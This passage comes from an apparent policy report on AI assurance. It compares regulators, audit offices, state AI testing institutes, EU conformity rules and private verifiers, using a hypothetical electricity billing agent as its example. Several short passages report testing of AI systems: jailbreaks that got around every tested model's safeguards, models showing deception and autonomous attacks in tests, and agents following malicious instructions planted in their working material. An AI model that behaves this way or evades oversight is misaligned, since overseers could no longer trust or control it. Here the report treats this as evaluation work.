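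Part of the solution is for verifiers to request less information. A firm that doesn't know what a verifier needs may withhold too much or share material irrelevant to the claim, and the UK government warns that unnecessary sharing creates security and privacy risks. An auditor checking claim (d), for example, needs the change history but not the model's parameters. The government has assigned a planned consortium to map which information each type of assurance requires, as a basis for guidelines on sharing.

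When the verifier does need the secrets, engineers can use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer puts in the model and the tester puts in the questions. The test runs inside, and only the kinds of results both sides agreed to release come out, such as a score for each type of attack. The tester never gets a copy of the model, and the developer can't train the next version to pass the questions because it never sees them. The hardware can also issue a cryptographic fingerprint of the software inside, so each side can confirm that the other hasn't swapped anything.

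The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, have piloted enclaves for evaluating AI. The UK government cites the pilot as an example of a technical solution but gives no results. The approach seems most useful for large developers, whose model parameters are worth stealing and whose testers may have dangerous questions, for example about biological weapons.

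The enclave would help less with the billing agent. The agent depends on a customer database, a payment tool and tariff documents, so the engineers would have to put working copies of all of them into the enclave or test the model alone. The tester would also need permission to read the full conversation whenever a score looked odd, and the vendor might want to keep those conversations sealed. A fingerprint of the tested version protects the supplier only if someone compares it with the version that is answering customers.

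## What do public bodies check, and what do they delegate?

Accountants and testing start-ups see only what the vendor agrees to show them. Some public bodies can demand more, while others also depend on the developer's goodwill. In its vision, the CDEI assigned some assurance work to "public sector assurance bodies" but did not list them. In the extended roadmap, it placed regulators, standards bodies and accreditation bodies among the "supporting structures", which mainly set requirements. It added that they can also provide assurance themselves, as the ICO does.

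Sorting public bodies by their legal powers is more useful than sorting them by name, because those powers determine what a body can find out about a company that is reluctant to cooperate.

| Public body | Basis of its access | What it examines | Would it examine the billing agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the ICO | Law, or the company's consent | Compliance with the laws it enforces | Yes, if it had concerns about customers' data |
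| National audit office | Law, mainly over government bodies | Government's own systems | Only if a public agency used it |
| State testing institute | Usually the developer's consent | Dangerous abilities of the most advanced models | No, though perhaps the model underneath |
| European Commission | Law, since August 2026 | General-purpose models | No, though perhaps the model underneath |

### Regulators that inspect

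The CDEI described a regulatory inspection as a type of compliance audit, in which a regulator checks whether an organisation's operations comply with the law. According to the CDEI, the ICO was preparing an AI auditing framework in 2021 with three parts: procedures for its own assurance and investigation teams, guidance on AI and data protection, and a toolkit for companies that wanted to audit themselves. The toolkit delegated some of the checking to companies, since the ICO has far too few staff to visit every company that uses AI.

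Most ICO audits take place with the organisation's consent. The two sides agree on a scope, then the auditors read policies and records, interview staff and see how the system handles personal data. They write recommendations and later check whether the organisation has acted on them. If an organisation refuses an audit, the Data Protection Act 2018 allows the ICO to issue an assessment notice, which can oblige it to hand over documents and let inspectors in.

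For the billing agent, the auditors would probably start with the impact assessment that data protection law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. They might ask why the agent can open ten years of payment history to answer a question about last month's bill, or how long the vendor keeps the transcripts. Their findings would be relevant to claim (b), about leaks, but the auditors would look for unlawful practices rather than run 3,000 trial conversations.

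*AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports the results of the ICO's audits of companies that make AI software for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. Some of the tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, such as ethnicity. Some guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from details such as their name, instead of asking. Others gathered far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of people who didn't know they were in them.

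Some companies made these guesses to check their tools for bias. The ICO considered the guesses too inaccurate for that purpose, and the companies often had no lawful basis for making them. A bias auditor who received only the table of results for each group might have calculated the impact ratios correctly but missed both problems.

The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part, which is a good result for consensual audits. However, the ICO reported its findings for the group as a whole, so a recruiter choosing between two tools couldn't tell from the report which one had the filter.

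A regulator's remit also limits what it checks. If the agent overcharges people because it misreads the standing charge, the complaint belongs mainly with Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. If it treats Polish speakers worse, the Equality and Human Rights Commission may take an interest. Claim (e), that the agent reduces complaints, has no obvious regulator unless the vendor's advertising misleads buyers. A clean ICO audit would therefore be reassuring about personal data but would not be evidence for the other claims.

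Regulators can also delegate an investigation but make the decision themselves. Britain's financial regulators have long been able to require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", often an accounting firm or consultancy, and the firm under examination pays for it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the data protection regulator a similar power. If the regulator suspected a leak in the billing agent, it could order the vendor to commission a technical report from an approved expert. The work might be much like a start-up's test, but the vendor couldn't narrow the questions or suppress the findings.

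### National audit offices

Governments also use algorithms, and a regulator may be reluctant to inspect another part of the state. National audit offices already examine how public agencies spend money and manage their operations, so they have access to those agencies and are used to publishing unwelcome findings.

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The country was still dealing with a scandal in which its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The auditors chose algorithms that were in use, affected citizens or businesses, and carried substantial risk. They included simple decision rules as well as more complex models, since a simple rule can also lead to someone being refused a benefit.

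The criteria came from a framework that the Court had published the year before. It covers four areas, with ethical questions running through all of them:

- governance and accountability, such as who answers for the algorithm and what it is meant to achieve
- the model and its data, including checks for bias
- privacy
- general IT controls, such as who can log in and change the software

Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police used an algorithm to forecast where and when incidents were likely, but didn't check it for bias. The National Office for Identity Data used one to judge the quality of passport photographs, but couldn't independently verify that it worked properly. That office and the justice ministry's migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without settling who was responsible for what.

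An agency that buys an algorithm has the same information problem as any other customer, including the electricity supplier, and in the two cases in the last finding, the agencies had not solved it before using the algorithms. The result does not mean that the six algorithms gave wrong answers, since an agency that never checks for bias may have a fair system without knowing it. It also does not show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient, because the auditors deliberately picked risky ones.

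A later Dutch audit covered far more systems in less depth. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems, including experiments, at 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. Such a survey relies mostly on agencies' own reports, but it can reveal systems that nobody would otherwise have thought to audit.

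In February 2024, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI for cybersecurity. The department's inventory listed two such systems, but officials told the auditors that one wasn't AI. The other was a tool for detecting personal information in data about cyber threats. The GAO checked the department's work on this tool against 11 practices from its own AI framework and found that the department had fully carried out four. For example, the department had not checked whether the tool's data were reliable.

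A private vendor can largely ignore these offices until it sells to government. If a public housing agency adopted the billing agent to answer questions about rent, auditors could ask the agency for the approval log behind claim (d). If the agency's contract didn't give it the right to see the log, it would have to explain why.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

State testing institutes put questions and tasks to AI models, much as testing start-ups do, but they look for different failures. The UK set up the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of DSIT, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its testers examine whether the most advanced models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether a model could evade human control. They also try to break the safeguards meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

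The institute is not a regulator. Developers have given it access by agreement, sometimes before a model's release, and they decide whether to release the model. When the government introduced the institute in 2023, it said that the tests would not be comprehensive and that the aim was not to declare any system "safe". This was sensible because passing tests doesn't prove that a system is safe, just as 3,000 conversations without a leak don't prove that an agent never leaks.

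The institute publishes research, software that other testers can use, and some results on particular models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though the effort required varied greatly. Experts took about 40 times as long to find an attack that unlocked help with biological misuse on the later of two models released six months apart. A buyer could learn from this that safeguards were improving in one area, but not whether a particular product was good enough.

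Shortly before August 2026, the institute warned that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks in tests, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

None of this work covers ordinary products. The institute wouldn't test whether the billing agent reads tariffs correctly, though it may have tested the language model on which the vendor built the agent. The vendor could then truthfully advertise the agent as "built on a government-tested model", but the test would have covered weapons and hacking, so the supplier still wouldn't know whether claims (a) to (e) were true.

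### The US centre and its missing reports

The American counterpart is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The centre also depends on agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the centre's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover pre-release evaluations and other research. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, and that the centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

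The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, a summary of the announcement in the newsletter Signal and Syntax. Developers may supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model can write an attack program if it refuses to write one, and an attacker may later find a way past the refusal.

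A public body does not need a developer's consent to test a model that anyone can download. In 2025 the centre tested downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published a comparison with American ones. It reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Because a government was judging its own industry's foreign rivals, there is reason to want the methods and data published.

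The centre has since stopped publishing its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials told the centre to pause the reports while the government carried out a new executive order. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

The centre's position has also weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

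Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. While the reports remain unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened them, and companies and the public can't use them to choose a model. The AP story contrasts this with car safety, where the US government runs crash tests and shares the results with the public.

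NIST still does some public measurement itself. In July it introduced an AI Technology Evaluation that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Using exclusive data should make the grades harder to inflate.

### Up to 30 days with the government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most powerful AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

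The agencies first develop a classified set of tests for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while still developing the model.

If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners to protect critical infrastructure. A bank, for example, might use the model to find security flaws in its software before criminals do.

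The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than the public release that press accounts often cite. Because the order says "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer only three. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so the order's definition wouldn't cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses.

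The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit. However, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the system amounts to soft compliance, because a company would have no real room to refuse once the White House saw a national security risk. Events in June lend her view some support. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models, and OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of one of its own models to partners whom officials approved one by one.

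The order gives NIST only a consulting role and doesn't mention NIST's testing centre. Instead, an intelligence agency decides which models are covered. That agency has strong expertise in cyberattacks but no tradition of publishing its test results.

### A review with secret rules

The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August, officials showed it to representatives of more than ten companies at a private meeting. Advisers told them that for now the review would cover only closed models, leaving out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

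On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of it for security, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. In their view, the government was gaining early access to powerful technology and the ability to restrict everyone else's access, with no way for the public to hold it to account. They also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing AI laws.

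Their other complaint was about competition. If only the largest companies have read the rules, those companies can plan their releases around them and perhaps influence the next draft. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

The exemption for open-weight models weakens this complaint a little, since their developers currently have no review to prepare for. A small company with a closed model is worse off. It can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it can't estimate the answer before spending money on training.

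There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass published questions and attackers could learn from the harder ones. This doesn't justify hiding who may see a model, how long a review can last or what happens when officials find a danger. A buyer who doesn't know the criteria learns almost nothing from being told that the government reviewed a model. Accountants insist that a report's users have access to its criteria for a similar reason. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released its framework on 10 September. In the same month, the president asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary accord.

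### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU, by contrast, has published binding rules, but it leaves much of the checking to developers. The AI Act (2024) sets out which systems count as high-risk and who must assess them before they go on sale. High-risk systems include those used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products that already need an outside check.

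The vendor's agent, which answers questions and pays small refunds, would probably not be high-risk. The vendor would mainly have to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. If the vendor added a feature that scored customers' creditworthiness before offering them a payment plan, that feature would be high-risk.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
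| Billing agent without credit scoring | No high-risk assessment needed | Not applicable |
| Credit scoring of customers | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face recognition, built fully to the EU's harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face recognition, not built fully to those standards | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
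| AI safety component in a lift | A notified body, under the rules for lifts | 2 August 2028 |

A developer that assesses itself checks its quality management system, technical documents and development process against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the product. This is first-party work, even though the mark looks official. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the CE mark, so a buyer who knows this can tell the difference.

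Notified bodies are often private companies. A member state designates them, usually with help from its accreditation service, but the developer picks one and pays it. For a face recognition system, the notified body examines the developer's quality management and technical documents. It can have access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the developer's evidence is insufficient. As a last resort, it can ask for the model's parameters. Most commercial verifiers have less access than this. If the system is for the police or immigration authorities, a public authority does the notified body's job instead.

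The EU's AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance before sale, even though a bad score can harm someone. The main argument for this is that outside assessors for AI were scarce when lawmakers wrote the Act, and a compulsory outside check with nobody to perform it would have stopped sales. The EU in effect delegates the check before sale, but public authorities can still inspect a system later and order its withdrawal. Until they do, a person wrongly refused credit depends on somebody noticing the error.

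The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. Until December 2027, a vendor that says its credit-scoring tool "complies with the EU's high-risk rules" is describing early, voluntary compliance, and a buyer should ask which standards the vendor used.

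### The Commission's own evaluations

The European Commission itself oversees general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and billing agents. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models, including by evaluating them.

The Commission would normally begin by asking the developer for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the model may pose serious risks across the EU, the Commission can demand access to the model through its ordinary interface or deeper access, including to the source code. It may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

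The Commission has a much stronger legal position than the British and American institutes because a refusal can itself lead to a fine. It has less experience of testing, which is presumably why the Act lets it bring in experts. Its power also applies to the model rather than the product, so a clean result wouldn't cover how the vendor had connected the model to its customer records.

### A testing service from a standards body

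The British Standards Institution (BSI) is hard to classify as public or private. The UK government recognises it as the national standards body, but it is a company with a royal charter rather than a government department, and it also sells testing and certification. It can't compel anyone to submit to a test.

The UK government says BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service is based on technical standards, which are meant to make the work consistent and repeatable. For bias, BSI uses ISO/IEC 24027, which standardises methods of measuring it across a system's life. Two BSI teams that tested the refund decisions behind claim (c) should therefore calculate bias the same way and get similar figures from the same data.

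The standard doesn't determine which refund ratio the vendor should report, 0.75 or 1.00. The government suggests that a future certificate against the standard could show that a verifier's audit methods are consistent. Such a certificate would cover the verifier rather than the agent.

BSI's name carries more authority with many buyers than a start-up's, and its familiarity with standards is an advantage. But a vendor that buys this service is buying a commercial test, and its contract with BSI determines which version of the system and which data the testers see.

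## How is the work divided between firms, start-ups and public bodies?

Other organisations besides BSI are hard to place in one of the CDEI's three groups. Some accounting firms read source code, at least one start-up writes its own standard, and the largest group of suppliers in the UK's AI assurance market is companies that develop AI themselves.

### Who is in the market

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimates that 524 companies supply AI assurance in the UK. They employed about 12,500 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is roughly their sales minus what they paid other businesses for supplies. The consultancy Frontier Economics produced the estimates and sorted the companies into 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 AI assurance specialists and 33 in-house adopters. The count excludes universities and non-profits because they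 don't sell assurance commercially.

Most of these companies are probably not independent verifiers. DSIT found that suppliers sell two main kinds of product: technical tools for assessing AI systems, and advice, training and help with procedures. A company that sells a bias-testing tool counts as a supplier even if its customers only use the tool on their own products. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government described third-party firms as a "relatively small portion" of the market but gave no figure. The specialists' share is a rough guide. They make up 16% of the companies and contribute £360 million, or 36% of the value added, though some of them presumably sell tools rather than their own assessments.

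Specialists and developers employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 companies, an average of two to three each. If the diversified firms include the big accounting firms, as seems likely, either those firms had very few people working on AI assurance in 2024 or the estimate left out auditors who work on it only part of the time.

The 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 but also says that DSIT's 2024 analysis identified 161 "UK-based assurance firms". DSIT's 2024 report doesn't mention 161, and no combination of its four groups adds up to that number. The most likely explanation is a narrower definition, which could exclude foreign companies that sell assurance in Britain, developers whose main business is something else, or both.

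The forecasts are even less reliable. In November 2024, DSIT projected a market of £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continued at about the rate of the previous five years, which works out at roughly 18% a year. Ten months later, the roadmap put the figure at £18.8 billion, provided that barriers to AI adoption fall. Reaching that would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. The government didn't publish the calculation in the roadmap, and a forecast that nearly triples in ten months is of little use to a buyer. The current mix of suppliers has probably changed too, since PwC's assurance service and AIUC's certificate both arrived after the count.

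### Reputation and the ability to pay

One economic reason for dividing the work is that buyers can't easily judge a verifier's report by reading it, so they rely on what the verifier would lose by being wrong. Suppose a start-up with two clients and an accounting firm with 2,000 clients both charge £60,000 to examine the billing agent. A careless report would put the start-up's two fees at risk, while the accounting firm could lose clients that have never bought anything related to AI.

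Deloitte, EY and PwC hope to use the reputations they built in financial auditing to sell AI assurance, according to Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*. Those reputations may help them gain the public's trust, because people in DSIT's focus groups judged whether to trust a technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks.

SOC 2 reports are a good test of the argument, with mixed results. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes a risk that a few accounting firms with few examiners will sign large numbers of reports for the customers of compliance software companies. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five such reports are the same apart from the client's logo. Many clients want a report only because a contract requires one, and they may never have heard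 of the firm that signs it. They rely on the reputation of SOC 2 itself, which all accountants share, so a careless firm can profit from a reputation it did little to earn. The profession has a reason to protect that reputation. In a notice in *System and Organization Controls*, AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about one compliance vendor and will act against members who broke its standards.

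A large firm can also compensate people who relied on a bad report, whereas a start-up with £500,000 in the bank can't pay a £4 million claim. But a firm with more to lose is more careful about what it signs. In 2025, EY's UK technology risk leader gave large liabilities as a reason for caution. The verifiers best able to pay for a wrong opinion on the agent's answers may therefore be the least willing to give one.

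Start-ups can partly make up for their small size with insurance. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that AIUC has raised $40 million for its combination of a standard and insurance, and argues that "the premium becomes the audit", because an insurer has to price the risk of leaks and false answers. But a policy that covers losses caused by the AI agent doesn't necessarily cover losses caused by a careless test. The supplier might still have to sue the start-up for those.

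### Skill, speed and legal power

For *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators work together, interviewed companies that sell AI assurance. Larger companies were more likely to offer a full technical audit, while smaller, less experienced ones often reviewed governance from a distance. Interviewees saw small providers as more agile but short of people and skills. They thought large providers could lack expertise in narrow fields such as face recognition and hiring algorithms.

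A large provider isn't necessarily an accounting firm, and accounting firms' own services also make the division of work less clear. KPMG offers hands-on testing of AI systems, according to Accounting Today's *Tech news*. Sensiba, a US accounting firm, sells agreed-upon procedures that include tests of accuracy and bias, the subjects of claims (a) and (c) (*AI Accuracy*). On 4 November, Sensiba (2026) announced that it had also become a fully accredited assessor for AIUC-1, which involves reviewing an agent's code, settings and logs.

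KPMG nevertheless went to AIUC to have its own agent tested. However good its testers are, KPMG can't be a third party to its own product, so going to AIUC doesn't show that it lacked the skill.

Start-ups seem to have an advantage in speed. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, as Sensiba notes, while the AICPA's revised SOC 2 criteria won't apply until the last day of 2027. The drawback for buyers is that AIUC-1 certificates from different quarters may be based on different requirements.

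Start-ups also have to sell tests that their customers may not know about. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with compliance audits, 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming. An electricity supplier that has never heard of red teaming is unlikely to ask for it, even if its main worry is claim (b), that the agent never leaks customers' data.

The groups differ more clearly in legal power, because no private verifier can order a company to open its records. Verifiers told the DRCF that some of them instead second staff to the client's team, some arrange remote access, and some make sure that contracts with the developer include a right of access. The electricity supplier should insist on such a clause before it buys the agent, when the vendor has more reason to agree.

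The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart lack this power too. But they can build tests from classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a government wouldn't give to a start-up.

### Who could take each of the five claims

For an ordinary product like the billing agent, the split might look like this:

| Claim | Who could check it | What they would need from someone else |
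|---|---|---|
| (a) At least 95% of billing questions answered correctly | A testing start-up, or an accounting firm using agreed-upon procedures | Proof of which version customers use, and an agreed answer key |
| (b) No leaks | A start-up for attacks, an accounting firm for access controls, the ICO for compliance with the law | The vendor's logs and a working copy of the agent |
| (c) Language groups treated equally | A start-up that does bias audits, or BSI | An agreed meaning of "equally", and a decision on who was entitled to a refund |
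| (d) Changes approved and logged | An accounting firm | A technical list of everything that can change the agent's answers |
| (e) Fewer complaints | An independent statistician working with the supplier | Control over who gets the agent, and the supplier's complaints records |

The third column matters because the supplier could draw the wrong conclusion even if each verifier does its own part correctly. Suppose the start-up tests version 4.4 on 3 July and reports 97% accuracy. The accounting firm should check the release records for whether customers were using 4.4 that week. If they weren't, the supplier shouldn't rely on the 97%.

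The accountants can also use the start-up's findings. If 12 of 100 attacks succeeded, the accountants can look for evidence that the vendor followed its own rule about failed tests before releasing that version.

A leak of real customer data would also concern the ICO. The supplier normally has 72 hours after learning of a reportable breach to notify the ICO, so anyone who finds one needs to tell the supplier immediately. If the start-up has signed a confidentiality agreement that lets it report only to the vendor, the supplier may hear late or never. Somebody at the supplier should read the verifiers' contracts side by side before the work starts.

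### Why claim (e) needs a controlled comparison

Claim (e), that the agent reduces complaints, may be the one the supplier's board cares about most, but it has no obvious verifier. Suppose that 2% of enquiries lead to a complaint in January, before the supplier installs the agent. The supplier cuts its prices in March. In April, it randomly assigns 25,000 customers to the agent and 25,000 to its staff, and each customer makes one enquiry. The agent's group makes 375 complaints (1.5%) and the staff's group 400 (1.6%).

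Complaints fell almost as much among customers who dealt with staff as among those who dealt with the agent, so most of the improvement must have another cause, probably the price cut. In April, the complaint rate was only 0.1 percentage points lower with the agent than with staff. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 points lower to 0.1 points higher, so the agent may not have reduced complaints at all. A vendor could still advertise a fall of a quarter by comparing the agent's April figure with January's.

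A smaller effect requires a larger trial to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 2% to 1.5%, the supplier would need about 10,800 customers in each group. For a fall from 1.6% to 1.5%, it would need about 240,000.

The supplier also has to count each complaint under the group to which it first assigned the customer. Otherwise the agent's figures would improve whenever it transferred an angry customer to human staff. The supplier should wait several weeks before counting, because customers may not complain until their next bill arrives.

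Neither of the two main kinds of product DSIT found on the market clearly includes a trial like this. The verifier can't run one alone, since only the supplier can decide which customers get the agent. The vendor has little reason to pay for one, because the result might be disappointing and would apply mainly to one supplier's customers. A university economist or a consultancy's statisticians could design the trial, and an accountant could check the complaints count and whether anyone had moved customers between groups.

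### The joint offering from AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a pairing of SOC 2 with AIUC-1. Bramwell reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It is still in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

An accounting firm signs the SOC 2 report on the vendor's controls. An AIUC-1 auditor writes a separate report, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. An accounting firm accredited by AIUC could do both audits, but its opinion on the vendor's controls wouldn't cover AIUC's attack tests.

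Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pairing a promising step. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, that assurance professionals know how to examine governance and controls, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai runs Schellman, which audits for AIUC-1 and so benefits if buyers agree, but version 4.3 of the billing agent supports the argument.

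A buyer could still misread the results. Suppose the SOC 2 report covers January to June, when the vendor was running versions 4.2 and 4.3, and AIUC tests version 4.4 in July. Both documents may be accurate, but the accountants haven't examined the approval of version 4.4, and nobody has attacked versions 4.2 and 4.3. The SOC 2 report could also cover the vendor's whole platform while the certificate covers only its chat agent.

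The word "comprehensive" could also mislead. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society, so a buyer should ask what the testers did under those two headings. Buyers can also take too much confidence from companies' own announcements. Fieldguide (2026) wrote that its AIUC-1 certification "validates" that its agents operate safely in audit and advisory work, but the certificate shows only that the agents met AIUC's requirements.

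### A market guided by standards

The division of labour also depends on who decides that a system must be checked. In the CDEI's 2021 roadmap, companies would mostly choose their own verifiers, while government and standards bodies would supply standards, guidance and accreditation to help them choose. Regulators would still enforce the law. Leaving the choice to companies would let verifiers try new methods without waiting for legislation, and a vendor of billing agents would not have to buy the same tests as a maker of medical devices.

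A market rewards quality only if buyers can see it. If buyers can't tell a thorough £60,000 examination from an £8,000 template report, the vendor has every reason to choose the template, and careful verifiers lose business to careless ones. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies of September 2026 leaves room for the same problem. Desai points out that it calls for outside assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to do them or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour.

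Supporters of the market can answer that standards and accreditation exist to make quality visible, and that large buyers can refuse poor reports. This is convincing where standards are mature, but for AI, the UK government concluded in 2025 that the market wasn't yet ready to get the full benefit of certifying verifiers' methods or accrediting the firms. Verifiers also told the DRCF that assurance can become box-ticking when standards aren't backed by enforceable regulation, and that law is hard to enforce without standards. The CDEI's plan may well work for billing agents, whose faults quickly show up on people's bills, but it is weaker for products whose faults stay hidden.

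### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and enforces them, while the government monitors the results and can revoke the licence. Several US bills on independent verification use related ideas.

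A private regulator can tell a company what to do, whereas a verifier only reports on it. Suppose the government decided that billing agents may give harmful advice in no more than one conversation in 10,000. One regulator might require tests before every release, while another might allow frequent releases but require live monitoring and automatic compensation. The vendor could choose either regulator, as long as that regulator's clients met the target. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better methods than a government department would invent, because the regulators would profit from finding them.

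Critics can object that vendors will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government can withdraw a regulator's licence, so a regulator that lowers its standards to win one client risks losing all of them. This deterrent works only if the government notices and is willing to act. Withdrawing the licence of a regulator with 60% of the market would be much harder, because its clients would suddenly need another regulator.

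The government also has to be able to measure the outcome. Overcharging customers leaves records, so an official could compare two regulators after a year. But if the harm is a once-in-50-years catastrophe, a lax regulator and a strict one may both go decades without one. Officials would then have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which takes much of the expertise the proposal was supposed to leave to the market.

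### Direct testing by the state

A government could instead do the testing itself. State testers don't need to please the companies they examine, they can use classified information, and they can demand access if the law gives them that power.

Public testing bodies have limited capacity. The US testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, and even a centre with far more money couldn't examine every billing agent each time its vendor edited a prompt. State testers are also exposed to political pressure. The US centre has stopped publishing reports, and a single official would find it harder to silence a private verifier with many clients.

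A defender of state testing can reply that it needn't cover everything. It makes most sense where a failure would be catastrophic and the tests are too dangerous to share, such as tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A law requiring publication of the results, with narrow exceptions for security, would make it harder to hide embarrassing ones.

The state could also help the private market by checking a sample of certifiers' work. Suppose officials picked 50 certified customer-service agents at random each year and repeated the certifier's tests. If one certified agent in ten no longer met the standard, officials would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that failed.

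## Can a verifier paid by the company it checks be independent?

In most of the arrangements described so far, the vendor chooses and pays the verifier. Some writers would call such a verifier a second party for that reason (for example, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, *Going pro?*, 2025). The electricity supplier can't tell from this label whether a paid start-up's score of 96% is accurate. To judge that, it needs to know how the vendor could affect the score.

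### How the client can influence the result

If one start-up fails half the agents it tests and another passes nearly all of them, a vendor with a doubtful agent can improve its chances by hiring the second, without offering a bribe. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, explain that auditors in such a market gain from a reputation for leniency. Fixing the fee regardless of the result only partly solves this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the verifier may still believe that next year's contract depends on this year's findings.

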